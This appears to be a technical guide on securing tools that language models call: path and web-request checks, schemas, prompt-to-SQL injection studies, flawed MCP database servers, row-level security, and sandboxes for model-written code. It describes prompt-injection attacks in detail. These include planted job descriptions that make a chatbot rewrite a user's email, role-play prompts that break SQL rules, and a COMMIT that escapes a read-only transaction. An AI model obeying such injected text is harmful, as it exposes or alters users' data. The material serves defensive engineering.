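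The fixes took nearly six months. Cyata reported the path problems on 24 June 2025, and the next day the report was marked "informative", meaning that it would not be treated as a vulnerability. On 6 July Cyata sent a second report describing the option injection and the code execution. Anthropic reopened the case later that month and accepted it in September. Arghire dates all three fixes to December in *Anthropic MCP Server Flaws Lead to Code Execution, Data Exposure*, but GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp-Server-Git package* puts the removal of `git_init` in version 2025.9.25 and the other two fixes in version 2025.12.18.

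The same server later had a path flaw that shows a risk of replacing commands with library calls. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026) describes the flaw in `git_add`, the tool that marks files for inclusion in the next saved version. The tool used a GitPython function that did not check whether a relative path stayed inside the repository, so a model could add files from outside it, and a later upload might have exposed them. The Git program does make that check, so the fix replaced the library function with a call to the command. A library call avoids the shell and the command's options, but it can also skip the program's own checks, and the developer has to find out which ones.

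### Where a web request can go

A tool that fetches web addresses, like the one in Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's concert application, raises the same problem on a network.

If the tool only ever needs one service, its developer can write the address and let the model fill in a value:

```
requests.get("https://api.shop.example/orders",
             params={"customer": customer_name},
             allow_redirects=False, timeout=10)
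```

Python's `requests` library encodes a query value before adding it to the address, so characters such as `&` and `#` cannot start a new parameter or cut the address short. This is the closest equivalent to a placeholder for a web address. Values in the path need more care, because ordinary encoding does not change dots and `..` can still refer to the level above. For an order number, the tool can avoid this problem by converting the value to an integer.

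Some tools have to accept a whole address. The tool should then parse it and compare the host, meaning the name of the machine, with a list of permitted ones. Searching the text for a permitted name is not enough. Both of these contain `shop.example`, and both lead to a different host:

```
https://shop.example.attacker.example/
https://shop.example@attacker.example/
```

In the web address `https://permitted.example@other.example`, the text between `//` and the @ sign is a user name, and `other.example` is the host. A parser separates these parts correctly, but the library that makes the request may use a different parser and split the address differently. The developer can reduce that risk by building a new address from the parts that passed the check. The check should also cover the protocol and the port, since a permitted machine may run an administration page on another port.

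A research assistant that reads arbitrary websites can't have a complete list of permitted hosts. It can still refuse internal destinations, but it must check numerical addresses, because anyone who owns a domain name can point it to `127.0.0.1`, the address a machine uses for itself. The tool has to look up the name and reject the request if any result belongs to the machine itself, a private network or another reserved range. Cloud platforms often serve credentials to their own machines from one of those ranges.

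This check has a race condition much like the one for files. In an attack called *DNS rebinding*, someone who controls the domain can answer the tool's first lookup with a public address and the library's second lookup with an internal one. To prevent this, the tool must connect to the numerical address it checked, but still use the original name to verify the site's certificate.

A permitted site can redirect a request to an internal address, and many libraries follow redirects automatically. The setting `allow_redirects=False` in the example stops this. A tool that needs redirects can follow a small number of them itself, repeating every check for each new address. An outgoing proxy, a server through which all the tool's requests must pass, can enforce the same rules even if the tool's code contains a mistake.

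A list of permitted hosts controls only where requests go. An attacker could still get the model to put private data into a request to a permitted site, which would expose the data if the attacker can read what arrives there.

### What a stricter schema adds

The schema for `find_orders` accepted the payload because it declared the name as a string. The schema for `show_changes` can be much narrower:

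```
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
   "view":   {"enum": ["summary", "full"]},
   "commit": {"type": "string",
              "pattern": "^[0-9a-f]{40}$"}},
 "required": ["view", "commit"],
 "additionalProperties": false}
```

An *enumeration*, marked `enum`, lists every permitted value. If the only permitted values are a summary and the full text, and the server enforces the list, an attacker who fully controls the model's output can still choose only between those two. A number range works similarly. Limiting a tool to returning 50 orders prevents a call from requesting a million, which correct quoting would not do.

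Some model providers offer *constrained output*. A model generates text in small pieces called tokens, and at each step the software excludes any token that would violate the schema. The model then cannot produce a third view, whatever an attacker tells it to do. This reduces failed calls, but it applies only to calls from that model through that provider. A stranger who reaches the server directly can send anything, so the server must validate every call again. Providers also differ in how much of JSON Schema they enforce, and some may treat a number range only as a hint. Python type annotations cannot replace validation on the server, because Python does not enforce them when the program runs.

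Many arguments have to remain free strings, such as a customer's name, a search term or the text of a ticket, and these still need protection at the sink. Each kind of sink needs its own treatment. The scanner that Sun and colleagues built accepts shell escaping for commands, address validation for web requests and path resolution for files.

### How strong is each guarantee?

| Strategy | What it guarantees | What the guarantee depends on | What it leaves open |
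|---|---|---|---|
| Argument array | No value can become shell syntax | The program starts without a shell | The program's own options, and the files or hosts that the value names |
| Boundary check on a path or address | The location that the tool checked is a permitted one | The tool then uses that same location | Who may read what lies inside the boundary |
| Typed schema | The value has a permitted form | The server enforces the schema on every call | Whatever a free string can contain |

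The argument array comes closest to a parameterised query, because its guarantee holds for every possible value without checking any of them. A boundary check has to test each value, so it can fail on a link or redirect that its developer overlooked. However, it tests only where the value leads, which is a much narrower question than whether the text looks malicious.

Of these defences, a schema varies most in strength. It removes the problem almost entirely for `view` but does almost nothing for a customer's name. Developers can often make a schema much more effective by changing what the tool asks for, such as an order number instead of a path, or a choice of two carriers instead of a tracking address.

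## What protects a database when the model writes the whole query?

`find_orders` can tell a customer where a parcel is, but it can't tell the shop's owner which month was best for shoes or which courier is late most often. A developer who wants an assistant to answer any such question may give it a free-form tool:

```
def run_query(sql):
    cur.execute(sql)
    return cur.fetchall()
```

Binding cannot protect `run_query`, because it only stops a value from changing a query structure that the developer has fixed, and here the model writes the structure. A more careful version could take values as a separate argument, but the model would still choose the tables and whether to filter by customer. If an attacker gets the model to write `SELECT email FROM users`, the query has no values to bind.

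In *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications*, Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues ruled out traditional SQL sanitisers for a similar reason. The model can write plain SQL with no template for user input to fill, so these tools have nothing to flag.

### Prompt-to-SQL injection

Pedro and colleagues call text that leads a model to write a harmful query *prompt-to-SQL injection*. They presented their study at ICSE, a software engineering conference, in 2025, but most of the models in it date from 2023, when they released a preprint.

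The test application was a job marketplace with a chatbot built on LangChain, a popular framework for connecting models to other software. LangChain put the user's question and a description of the tables into a prompt, the model wrote a query, LangChain ran it, and the model turned the result into an answer. The chatbot's database account could read and change everything.

With LangChain's standard instructions, the chatbot ran whatever anyone asked for, including a command to delete the users table. Pedro and colleagues then added rules to the prompt, one of which forbade changes to the database. Simply asking the model to ignore this rule failed, but the model broke it when told to play an assistant that could run any SQL. Another rule limited users to their own records, and the model broke it when a user claimed to be somebody else.

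An attacker could also leave instructions in the database without using the chatbot, because anyone could post a job and the model read the description when another user asked about vacancies. One planted description made the chatbot say there were no jobs. Another made it replace a user's email address with the attacker's, which could let the attacker reset that user's password. The chatbot then ran an ordinary query so its answer looked normal. This attack needed a version of the chatbot that could run several queries per question.

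Pedro and colleagues ran each attack 20 times on GPT-3.5. Every attack worked every time, except that the false "no jobs" answer succeeded in 60 per cent of runs on the multi-query version.

They then tried seven models. Five of them (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2 and Vicuna) could run both versions of the chatbot reliably and were vulnerable to every attack. On PaLM 2 and Llama 2, the email attack changed the address, but the answer then revealed the attack or the model repeated the update endlessly. Guanaco and Tulu were vulnerable wherever they worked well enough to test. GPT-4 was the hardest to attack and needed the most elaborate prompts. All seven models are now obsolete, so these results are mainly of historical interest.

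The researchers also hired two security analysts to attack five open-source applications, giving each analyst up to three hours per application. The analysts succeeded in 22 of the 23 possible cases, counting each attack on each model separately. Two design choices had already ruled out other cases. One application's code blocked any query that changed data, and another ran exactly one query per question, so a planted instruction could not trigger a second.

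Newer models have not solved the problem. In *Data Agents Under Attack*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted SQL in stored data and tested six systems that answer questions by querying databases. In an open-source system called DB-GPT, the planted SQL had some unauthorised effect in 11 of 25 tests (44 per cent) with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12 of 25 (48 per cent) with GPT-5.2. Google's BigQuery agent was vulnerable in 24 per cent of tests and Databricks' agent in none. Databricks' agent often cited a policy when it blocked an attack, but the study does not separate the model's refusals from the platform's own access rules.

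Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues returned to the subject in a 2025 magazine article, *Words Become SQL*. They list three CVE entries for frameworks that ran model-written SQL with little filtering, though they say public reports of customers losing databases this way are still rare. They consider it incidental that better models are more resistant, and conclude that controls outside the model are still needed.

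### Four defences and their costs

Pedro and colleagues built four defences into LangChain and tested them against their own attacks.

| Defence | Attacks it stopped | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Query checking | Deleting or changing data, including the planted email change | 0.7 milliseconds |
| Query rewriting | Reading other users' records | 1.87 milliseconds |
| Preloading | Reading other users' records | Longer prompts |
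| A second model as guard | Both planted instructions | 0.43 seconds |

*Query checking* parses the model's SQL and rejects anything except a `SELECT` statement. The 0.7-millisecond delay attributed to it may belong to a different defence, because the preprint did not include query checking and gives the same figure for preloading. A delay that short would be trivial in a chat with either defence.

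*Query rewriting* replaces each sensitive table in the query with a smaller one. If user 5 gets the model to write `SELECT email FROM users`, the software changes it to this:

```
SELECT email FROM (
    SELECT * FROM users WHERE user_id = 5
) AS users_alias
```

The query now returns one address, whatever the model intended.

With *preloading*, the application looks up the user's own records before the conversation and puts them in the prompt, so the model has less need to query the database. This uses a lot of tokens when there are many records. Preloading alone is also weak protection, because the model can still write a query unless the developer removes its access to the tables.

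The guard is a second model that checks query results before the main model receives them and stops the process if they appear to contain an attack. The best version, running on GPT-3.5, caught all 60 of the prompts the analysts planted. A version given the results without the user's question caught 55 per cent. On a set of 1,120 prompts, many written by a model, the best version caught 99.55 per cent, missing about five.

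Those rates are high, but the prompts were not designed to fool the guard, and Pedro and colleagues accept that a targeted attack might. The guard raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results, though its true false-positive rate could still be about 2 per cent. The reported time of 0.43 seconds per check looks too low, because the 60 prompts took 64.15 seconds, or 1.07 seconds each. Dividing that total by 150, the size of the harmless set, would give 0.43.

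The 2023 preprint of *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, by Pedro, Carreira and colleagues, used database permissions where the later version uses query checking. The application kept two database connections open. The chatbot's connection used a *role*, a named set of permissions, that could only read data, while the rest of the application used an unrestricted role. This stopped the same attacks as query checking, with negligible overhead. The later version left it out because developers have to set up roles in the database rather than in LangChain. That is a reasonable limit for a paper about LangChain extensions, but it doesn't make roles a weaker defence, and the paper still advises developers to use them.

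### The reference Postgres server

Anthropic's reference MCP server for PostgreSQL accepted whole queries and promised that they could only read. Datadog Security Labs found that this promise depended on a *transaction*, a group of statements that the database treats as one unit. For each call, the server sent this sequence:

```
BEGIN TRANSACTION READ ONLY
<the text from the tool call>
ROLLBACK
```

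Inside a read-only transaction, PostgreSQL refuses a command to delete a table. The final `ROLLBACK` ends the transaction and cancels anything left over.

However, the server sent the model's text through a function that accepted several statements separated by semicolons. `COMMIT` ends a transaction, so if the text began with `COMMIT`, everything after it ran outside the read-only transaction. An attacker could ask the assistant to run such text as part of a supposed migration, and the database would run anything the server's account had permission to run. When the server then sent `ROLLBACK`, PostgreSQL issued only a warning that no transaction was in progress.

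Datadog recommends a restricted role in any case. If the account has no permission to delete or change tables, an attacker who gets out of the transaction still cannot do either. The role would also have limited the damage if the developers had missed some other way out of the transaction.

A restricted role did not fully protect the server's other users. To save time, the server kept a *pool* of open database connections and reused them for later calls. In PostgreSQL, even a restricted role may change many of its own connection settings. In Datadog's demonstration, the submitted SQL ended the transaction and then set the maximum time for a statement to one millisecond. For the next person to get that connection, any slower query failed. The problem lasted until the connection had been idle for ten seconds and the pool discarded it. Table permissions don't prevent this attack, because it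 doesn't access any table.

Datadog's patch sent the query text as a prepared statement with no values, which limited it to one statement, so nothing could follow a `COMMIT`. It also made the server close the connection after each call instead of returning it to the pool, so a changed setting could not affect anyone else. Every query therefore needs a new connection, but the delay is unlikely to matter much when a model takes seconds to write a query.

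The patch restored the read-only restriction but did not limit what a query could read. A read-only transaction also does not fully restrict powerful accounts. For example, a PostgreSQL superuser can run a program on the database's machine with a single statement that changes no table. The server therefore still needed the restricted role after the patch.

A researcher reported the flaw on 27 November 2024, eight days after the server's first release. Datadog found it independently and reported it with a patch on 1 April 2025. Zed Industries, which maintained its own copy of the server, released the fix on 9 April. Anthropic fixed its source code and archived the project on 29 May, but the package that people downloaded stayed unpatched.

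### Validators that read the query

According to Akamai, Apache Doris's MCP server relied on a security manager rather than a transaction. The manager checked each user's token, assigned a clearance level from public to secret, and validated every query before running it. It failed because the validator did not examine everything that reached the database.

In CVE-2025-66335, the validation check covered only the first part of the query and skipped the database name, a minor argument through which an attacker could add statements. Checking the complete string just before it went to the database could have caught attacks on this flaw.

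Accounts of the severity differ. Apache's advisory, *CVE-2025-66335* (Chen, 2026), rates the vulnerability moderate, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66335* (2026) gives it 5.3 out of 10. But Akamai says anyone with access to a connected client could run arbitrary commands on the Doris database. The damage would have depended on the permissions of the account the server used.

Version 0.6.1 fixed the flaw and a related one described in stack.watch's *Apache Doris <=0.6.0 SQL Injection via Metadata Query (MCP Server)* (2026). In the second flaw, the server pasted a database name into a query about the database's structure and ran the query without passing on the caller's authorisation. The query bypassed the validator because it took a different path through the code.

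Akamai found a simpler validator in the MCP server for Apache Pinot, another analytics database. The validator checked only that a query began with `SELECT`, so it allowed queries on any table. The affected versions also accepted calls over the network without a login.

A query's first word doesn't reliably show whether the query is harmless. In PostgreSQL, a `SELECT` can call a stored function that deletes rows, while many harmless queries begin with `WITH`. A better validator parses the complete query and accepts only statements, tables and functions on an allowlist. But it has to parse SQL exactly as the database does, and someone has to update the allowlist when new functions are added.

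The database's own permission check avoids both problems. It runs after the database has parsed the query, so no second parser can interpret the query differently. It also applies to every query on a connection, including those the server's developers forgot about.

A validator is still useful as an extra layer. The ban on write queries in one of Pedro and colleagues' five applications blocked the attacks that needed to write. A validator can also give the model a clear explanation of what to change, whereas a database might return only a permission error.

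### Limits that the database enforces

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* says that generated SQL needs a sandbox less than generated Python does, partly because databases come with access rights. An operator has to configure these rights, though, and the default account in a quick demonstration often has all of them.

A **read-only role** should have permission to read only the tables the assistant needs. PostgreSQL can also grant access to individual columns, so an assistant that reports on sales can read prices but not email addresses.

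A **restricted view** is a stored query that behaves like a table. An operator can create a view of monthly totals and give the role access to it but not to the underlying orders table. This works because a PostgreSQL view, by default, reads that table with the view owner's permissions. The same default can cause problems if the operator expects the table's rules to apply to the person asking.

*Row-level security* attaches a condition to a table. The database then processes only rows for which the condition is true, according to Crunchy Data's *Row Security Policies*. If an operator turns row security on but writes no policy, nobody subject to it sees any rows, according to Arenadata's *Row security policies*. This is a safe way to fail. Row security does not cover operations on a whole table, such as emptying it, so the role must lack permission for those.

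A *replica* is a copy of the database that is updated as the original changes. No query can change the data in a read-only replica, and a very slow query on it slows the shop's checkout little or not at all. A replica protects confidentiality only if the operator leaves sensitive tables out of it.

Time limits matter because a permitted query can still do harm. Wang and colleagues got one system to join two tables of 13.8 million rows each without a condition, which pairs every row in one table with every row in the other. The system had no way to cancel a query and stopped responding for half an hour. PostgreSQL can stop a statement after a set time, but Datadog's demonstration showed that a query's text may be able to change that setting. If each connection runs only one statement, the text cannot extend its own limit, because the timer is already running when the statement starts.

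Row limits work best when the tool enforces them as it fetches the results. LangChain's standard prompt only contained an instruction for the model to request a small number of rows. However, a row limit does not reduce the work needed to compute an answer, since a query that totals ten million orders returns a single row.

### One role for each shop

Suppose the company behind the support assistant now hosts several hundred shops and keeps all their orders in one table. Each shop is a *tenant*, a customer whose data is stored in the same database as other customers'. Staff at any shop can ask the assistant about their shop's sales, and the model writes the SQL.

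The operator creates a database role for each shop. For shop 7, the setup looks like this:

```
CREATE ROLE shop_7 LOGIN;
GRANT SELECT (id, shop, item, status, price)
    ON orders TO shop_7;

ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders
    FOR SELECT USING (shop = current_user);
```

The `GRANT` lets the role read five columns and change nothing. The operator needs to write only one policy for all shops, which compares the `shop` column with the name of the role running the query. When somebody from shop 7 logs in, the tool's code uses their session to choose the role `shop_7` and opens a connection with it. The tool has no argument that lets the model choose the role.

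Say that shop 7 has three orders, for £20, £30 and £50, and shop 8 has two, for £400 and £600.

| What the model writes | What the database returns |
|---|---|
| `SELECT sum(price) FROM orders` | 100 |
| `SELECT sum(price) FROM orders WHERE shop = 'shop_8'` | An empty total |
| `SELECT id, price FROM orders WHERE shop = 'shop_8' OR 1=1` | Shop 7's three orders |
| `SELECT customer FROM orders` | A permission error |
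| `DELETE FROM orders` | A permission error |

The model forgot to filter by shop in the first query, and the answer is still correct. The third query contains the condition that exposed every order in the original `find_orders`. It fails here because the database applies the policy in addition to the query's own condition, as if the model had written this:

```
WHERE shop = current_user AND (shop = 'shop_8' OR 1=1)
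```

No `SELECT` on this table through this connection can return another shop's orders, whether the model made a mistake, a member of staff tricked it, or a customer planted instructions in an order.

The guarantee depends on how the database is set up. PostgreSQL's documentation warns that superusers always bypass row security, and that a table's owner does too unless the owner chooses to be subject to it. By default, then, the policy has no effect if the tool connects with the account that created the table. Some stored functions run with their owner's permissions rather than the caller's and can read rows that the caller cannot, so the operator has to check which of them `shop_7` may call. Bytebase's *Postgres Row Level Security (RLS)* notes that PostgreSQL combines several policies for the same command with OR, so adding a second policy can make more rows visible.

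The tool must also log in directly as `shop_7`. If it logs in with a more powerful account and then switches role, the model's SQL may be able to switch back. A common alternative, shown by Bytebase, has a similar weakness. All tenants share one role, and the policy reads the tenant's number from a connection setting. This works well when developers write every query, but a `SELECT` can call PostgreSQL's `set_config` function, so a model that writes the query may be able to change that number.

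Separate roles are manageable for several hundred shops but awkward for a million individual customers. For the customers, a fixed-template tool that takes the customer's number from the session is usually simpler.

### Permitted queries that reveal too much

Permissions apply to one query at a time, but a user can combine the answers to several. Wang and colleagues give the example of a user who may see total tax by region but not any individual's tax. The user asks for the total over all regions, then for the total without the North, where only one taxpayer lives. Subtracting the second total from the first gives that person's tax. Requiring each total to cover at least ten people would not stop this, because both totals cover far more.

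In tests, a series of permitted questions exposed protected data in 16 to 44 per cent of attempts on DB-GPT, depending on the model, and in 12 per cent of attempts on BigQuery's agent. Databricks' agent leaked no protected data under this attack, but it leaked some in 4 per cent of tests where the attacker set a broad goal and the agent planned the queries itself.

Fei and Yang (2026), in *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control*, mention a similar case, in which a user who cannot read salaries calculates them by multiplying hourly wages by hours worked. An operator who notices the connection can prevent this by hiding either column. Catching a series of questions that together reveal restricted data requires a record of what each user has already learned, which ordinary permission systems do not keep.

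Fei and Yang's main concern is that strict permissions make an assistant less useful. Suppose a sales analyst asks which departments earn the most per employee. The model writes a correct query that uses the employees table, but the analyst's role can't read that table, so the database returns an error. No data leaks, but the analyst gets no answer, even if a permitted query could have provided one. Describing the role's permissions in the prompt may reduce such failures. The database still has to enforce those permissions, because Fei and Yang found that models given the rules wrote forbidden queries anyway, sometimes after reasoning correctly about what the rules allowed.

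### When a narrower tool is enough

Pedro and colleagues' first recommendation to developers is to use parameterised queries or fixed interfaces instead of letting a model write SQL. Datadog considers this the obvious solution in a traditional application, but says that agents often need more open-ended tools.

There is a useful middle ground, in which the model chooses the parts of a report and the developer writes the SQL for each part:

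```
MEASURES = {"orders": "count(*)", "income": "sum(price)",
            "average": "avg(price)"}
GROUPS = {"month": "date_trunc('month', placed_on)",
          "status": "status", "courier": "courier",
          "country": "country"}

query = ("SELECT " + GROUPS[group] + ", " + MEASURES[measure]
         + " FROM orders WHERE item = %s GROUP BY 1")
cur.execute(query, (item,))
```

Three measures and four groupings give 12 kinds of report for every item in the shop. The tool can find the best month for shoes, but it can't identify which courier is late most often until somebody adds a measure for late parcels. If the operator records the questions the tool can't answer, the developer can see which measures are worth adding. Narrow queries are also easier to make fast, because the developer knows them in advance.

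This kind of I/O is usually enough for a public support desk, where most customers ask the same few questions and anyone can send a message. Free-form SQL makes more sense for analysts whose questions nobody can predict, especially if they already have database accounts. The assistant can then connect with the analyst's own permissions, or a read-only subset of them, so a planted instruction cannot make it reach data that the analyst could not.

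*Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026), a survey of systems that turn questions into queries, recommends read-only execution and validation of the generated SQL. In fields such as finance and healthcare, it also advises letting users review and override queries. Review helps most when the user can read SQL. A shop owner may have little basis for approving a query with three joins, so the connection's permissions have to be set correctly before the user asks a question.

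## How does a sandbox contain code and commands written by a model?

A database can refuse a query because it has permissions for each table. A shell or a Python runtime has no such permissions of its own, and runs whatever its user account allows. Here is a tool that lets the shop's assistant analyse a spreadsheet:

```
def run_python(code):
    return subprocess.run(["python3", "-c", code],
                          capture_output=True, text=True).stdout
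```

The shop's owner exports a year of deliveries to `deliveries.csv` and asks which courier is late most often. The model writes a short program and the tool runs it. Like `run_query`, this tool is free-form and has no fixed template, and no checker can work out in general what an arbitrary program will do. A sandbox limits the damage that even a malicious program can do, so there is no need to predict the program's behaviour.

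A model can write malicious code even when its user is honest. In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a test, AIShellJack, to measure how easily outside text can influence the commands a model runs. They put 314 malicious instructions, one at a time, into coding-rule files, which developers download to tell a model how to write code for a project. They asked two products, the code editor Cursor and the assistant GitHub Copilot, to tidy up a project. The model ran commands that matched the malicious instruction in 41 to 84 per cent of cases, depending on the product, model and project.

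The researchers set both products to run commands without asking for approval, and they counted partial matches as successes, but in a manual check about 90 per cent of the successful attacks carried out the whole action. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones resist attacks better. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a different test succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time on a single attempt, and 5 to 6 per cent after 100 attempts that adapted to its responses.

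Attackers and testers have repeatedly bypassed both filters on command text and prompts that ask a person for approval. Limits on what a command can do still apply when those checks fail.

### From user accounts to file rules

A program can't open a file or a network connection by itself. It has to make a *system call*, a request that the kernel either carries out or refuses. Suppose that the model's program contains this line:

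```
open("/home/shop/.aws/credentials").read()
```

Suppose a file holds the keys to a shop's cloud account. The simplest protection is to run the tool under a separate user account. If the tool runs as `analysis` and only `shop` may read the file, the kernel returns an error when the tool tries to open it. This adds almost no overhead, but the tool still shares the network with the rest of the machine and can read any file that is open to all accounts. A coding assistant usually runs under the developer's own account, so account permissions don't protect the developer's files from it.

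Linux can also use *namespaces* to give a program its own view of the system. If the program's file namespace contains only Python and the spreadsheet, the program can't open the credentials file, whatever that file's permissions. A process namespace hides other running programs, and a network namespace can leave the program without outside connections. Bubblewrap, a small program that sets up namespaces without administrator rights, starts in about 30 milliseconds, according to *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026).

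A *system-call filter* limits how much of the kernel a program can use. Linux has several hundred system calls, and a program that analyses a spreadsheet needs only some of them. The Linux filter, seccomp, blocks the others, which may include rarely used features with undiscovered bugs. It does little to protect the credentials, because Python needs the call that opens files. The filter also can't safely allow or block that call based on the file's path, because there is a gap between check and use, as in `read_note`.

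File-access rules do that job better. With *Landlock*, another Linux feature, a program gives up access to everything outside a list of folders before the untrusted code starts, and the kernel applies the list each time that code opens a file. Seatbelt does something similar on macOS. Wang and Zheng's tool, Sandlock, combines Landlock with seccomp. On their workstation, it added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a command and did not measurably slow Redis, a fast database.

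None of these layers stops a program from using all the machine's memory. Linux can prevent this with *control groups*, or cgroups, which cap the memory, processor time and number of processes for a group of programs. Sandlock avoids cgroups and instead counts the memory a program requests. Wang and Zheng consider this sufficient for careless code, but weaker than cgroups against code written to exhaust the kernel's memory.

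The kernel enforces all these limits, and the sandboxed program shares that kernel with the rest of the machine. A program that takes control of the kernel through a bug can remove these limits. Wang and Zheng exclude attacks that exploit kernel bugs from those Sandlock is meant to stop.

### Containers, gVisor and microVMs

A container combines namespaces and cgroups with a packaged set of files, and often a system-call filter. Programs in containers typically run at close to their normal speed, according to *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* (2021). Wang and Zheng give a start-up time of about 300 milliseconds for the container system Docker when it runs without administrator rights.

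Containers still share the host's kernel, so a kernel bug that affects one container affects every container on the machine (*Tracekit Box*, 2026). *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products that run code for AI agents. In Daytona, the only one built on ordinary containers, the kernel version inside the sandbox was identical to the host's.

gVisor puts a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. When the model's program makes a system call, such as one to open a file, gVisor handles it itself and makes its own, more limited calls to the host. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's test, gVisor's filter allowed 84 kinds of system call to the host. An attacker would normally have to break gVisor and then find a bug in the host's kernel that those calls can reach.

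*Mewz* (2024) notes that intercepting every call adds overhead, but also says that gVisor starts faster and uses less memory than a virtual machine. Wang and Zheng, however, give start-up times of about 200 milliseconds for gVisor and 100 for the virtual machine Firecracker. The comparison depends partly on when the timing stops. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) measured a slower start for Firecracker than Firecracker's developers had reported, because it timed the start of the whole container and not just the virtual machine.

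A *virtual machine* uses processor features to run a complete second operating system with its own kernel. A *microVM* is a virtual machine with most of the simulated hardware removed. The best known is Firecracker, which Amazon developed for its cloud. *Study of Firecracker MicroVM* (2020) repeats the project's claims that it boots within 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 MB of memory per machine. *Putting a Padlock on Lambda* (2023) cites a memory overhead of about 3 MB for Firecracker and 131 MB for QEMU, an older and more general virtual machine. These figures exclude the memory that the guest operating system needs.

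If the model's program exploits a kernel bug inside a microVM, it takes over the guest's kernel but still has to escape through Firecracker. Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran a small data-analysis script 100 times each in a Firecracker product, gVisor and a container, and counted the different system calls that reached the host. There were 13 from the Firecracker product, 41 from gVisor and 62 from the container. Each additional kind of call exposes more of the host's kernel to attacks that a program could attempt.

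A separate kernel also helps prevent neighbouring programs from slowing each other down. *Locked In, Leaked Out* (2025) ran one program alongside up to seven others that used memory heavily. In a container and in gVisor, the program slowed down as more neighbours started, because they all competed for the same locks in the host's kernel. Under Firecracker, it was slower just after start-up, but after that the neighbours had no effect. Other tasks are slower in these stronger sandboxes even without neighbours. *Goldilocks Isolation* found that copying memory was noticeably slower in both gVisor and Firecracker. *A Fresh Look at the Architecture and Performance of Contemporary Isolation Platforms* found that secure containers, which add isolation to ordinary ones, performed worst overall, especially when reading and writing data.

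Products of the same type can differ. Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked whether a sandboxed program could reach 14 kernel features that attackers had exploited in the past. It could reach five in gVisor, 11 in the container, and seven, 11 and 12 in the three microVM products. The microVM product with 12 is not necessarily weaker than the container, because features inside a microVM generally belong to the guest's kernel, and exploiting one does not by itself affect the host. But the spread among the microVM products shows how much depends on configuration. Products also differ in how often their components are updated. The self-hosted version of E2B, one of the microVM products, had used the same default build of Firecracker for 399 days.

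### WebAssembly

*WebAssembly* is a format for compiled programs that a runtime can isolate within a single process. A WebAssembly program can address only its own block of memory and can't make system calls. It can call only the functions that the runtime provides, so if none of them opens files, the program can't read the credentials. The WebAssembly System Interface (WASI) is a standard set of such functions that lets an operator grant access to one folder and nothing else.

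This isolation can fail if the runtime has bugs or an operator grants too much access, so *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) overstates it by calling it "bulletproof". The paper also describes the speed as near-native. The main practical drawback is compatibility. Python and any library with compiled parts need a WebAssembly version, which is feasible for a calculation but awkward for a coding agent that uses compilers, Git and package installers. Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II* reports that ChatGPT's Canvas feature ran WebAssembly in the user's browser, while its data-analysis tool ran code in Docker containers.

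| Mechanism | Boundary | What it shares with the host | Start-up time, according to Wang and Zheng |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlock and seccomp (Sandlock) | Listed files, ports and system calls | The kernel | 6 ms |
| Namespaces (bubblewrap) | The program's view of the system | The kernel | 30 ms |
| Container (Docker) | View, packaged files and resources | The kernel | 300 ms |
| User-space kernel (gVisor) | A second kernel in software | A limited part of the kernel | 200 ms |
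| MicroVM (Firecracker) | Virtual hardware and a separate kernel | The processor and a few kernel functions | 100 ms |
| WebAssembly | One block of memory and the functions provided | The runtime's process | Not given |

Start-up time matters most for coding agents, which may run dozens of commands a minute. If an agent ran 40 commands a minute, each in a new sandbox, start-up would take 12 seconds of every minute with Docker and a quarter of a second with Sandlock. The agent could keep one container open for the whole session, but then an early command could leave something behind that affects a later one. The spreadsheet tool runs one program per question, so the 300 milliseconds Docker takes to start is short compared with the time the model takes to write the program.

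### A policy for one CSV file

The spreadsheet tool needs very little. It has to read one file, run Python and return some text. A container can enforce this, and the developer can add gVisor or a microVM if several companies will use the same machine:

```
subprocess.run(
    ["docker", "run", "--rm", "-i",
     "--network", "none",
     "--read-only", "--tmpfs", "/tmp:size=64m",
     "--mount", "type=bind,readonly,"
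                "src=/srv/jobs/812/deliveries.csv,dst=/data.csv",
     "--user", "1000", "--cap-drop", "ALL",
     "--security-opt", "no-new-privileges",
     "--memory", "512m", "--memory-swap", "512m",
     "--cpus", "1", "--pids-limit", "64",
     "analysis", "timeout", "-s", "KILL", "30", "python3", "-"],
    input=code, capture_output=True, text=True)
```

The developer writes every option, and the model supplies only `code`. The program can read the spreadsheet but not change it. The rest of the container's files are also read-only, except in `/tmp`, where the program can write up to 64 MB of temporary files. The program has no network connection, runs as an ordinary user and can't gain further privileges. Docker does not pass on the host's environment variables by default, so any keys stored in them stay outside the container.

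The program can use at most half a gigabyte of memory, one processor, 64 processes and 30 seconds. Docker deletes the container when the program ends, and the application can then delete its own copy of the spreadsheet. Every question gets a new container, so one shop's program can't leave anything behind for the next shop's program. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* also recommends separate environments for users who must not share data.

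The code that starts the container runs outside it. A program inside must not be able to control Docker, because it could then start a second container with access to the whole machine. Anthropic gives a similar warning in the documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code.

Now suppose that an attacker has full control of what the model writes.

| What the program tries | What happens |
|---|---|
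| Delete every file it can find | It can delete only its own temporary files |
| Read the cloud credentials | The file does not exist in the container, and the environment contains no keys |
| Send the spreadsheet to another server | The connection fails because there is no network |
| Use up the machine's memory | The kernel stops the program when it passes 512 MB |

Temporary files in this setup stay in memory and count towards the same 512 MB. A program that keeps starting copies of itself cannot exceed 64 processes, and one that never finishes is stopped at the time limit.

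A program could still crash the tool by printing endlessly. `capture_output` holds all of the program's output in the tool's memory, which is outside the container and its memory limit, and a program could print several gigabytes in 30 seconds. The finished version has to read the output in chunks and stop the job after, say, 100,000 characters.

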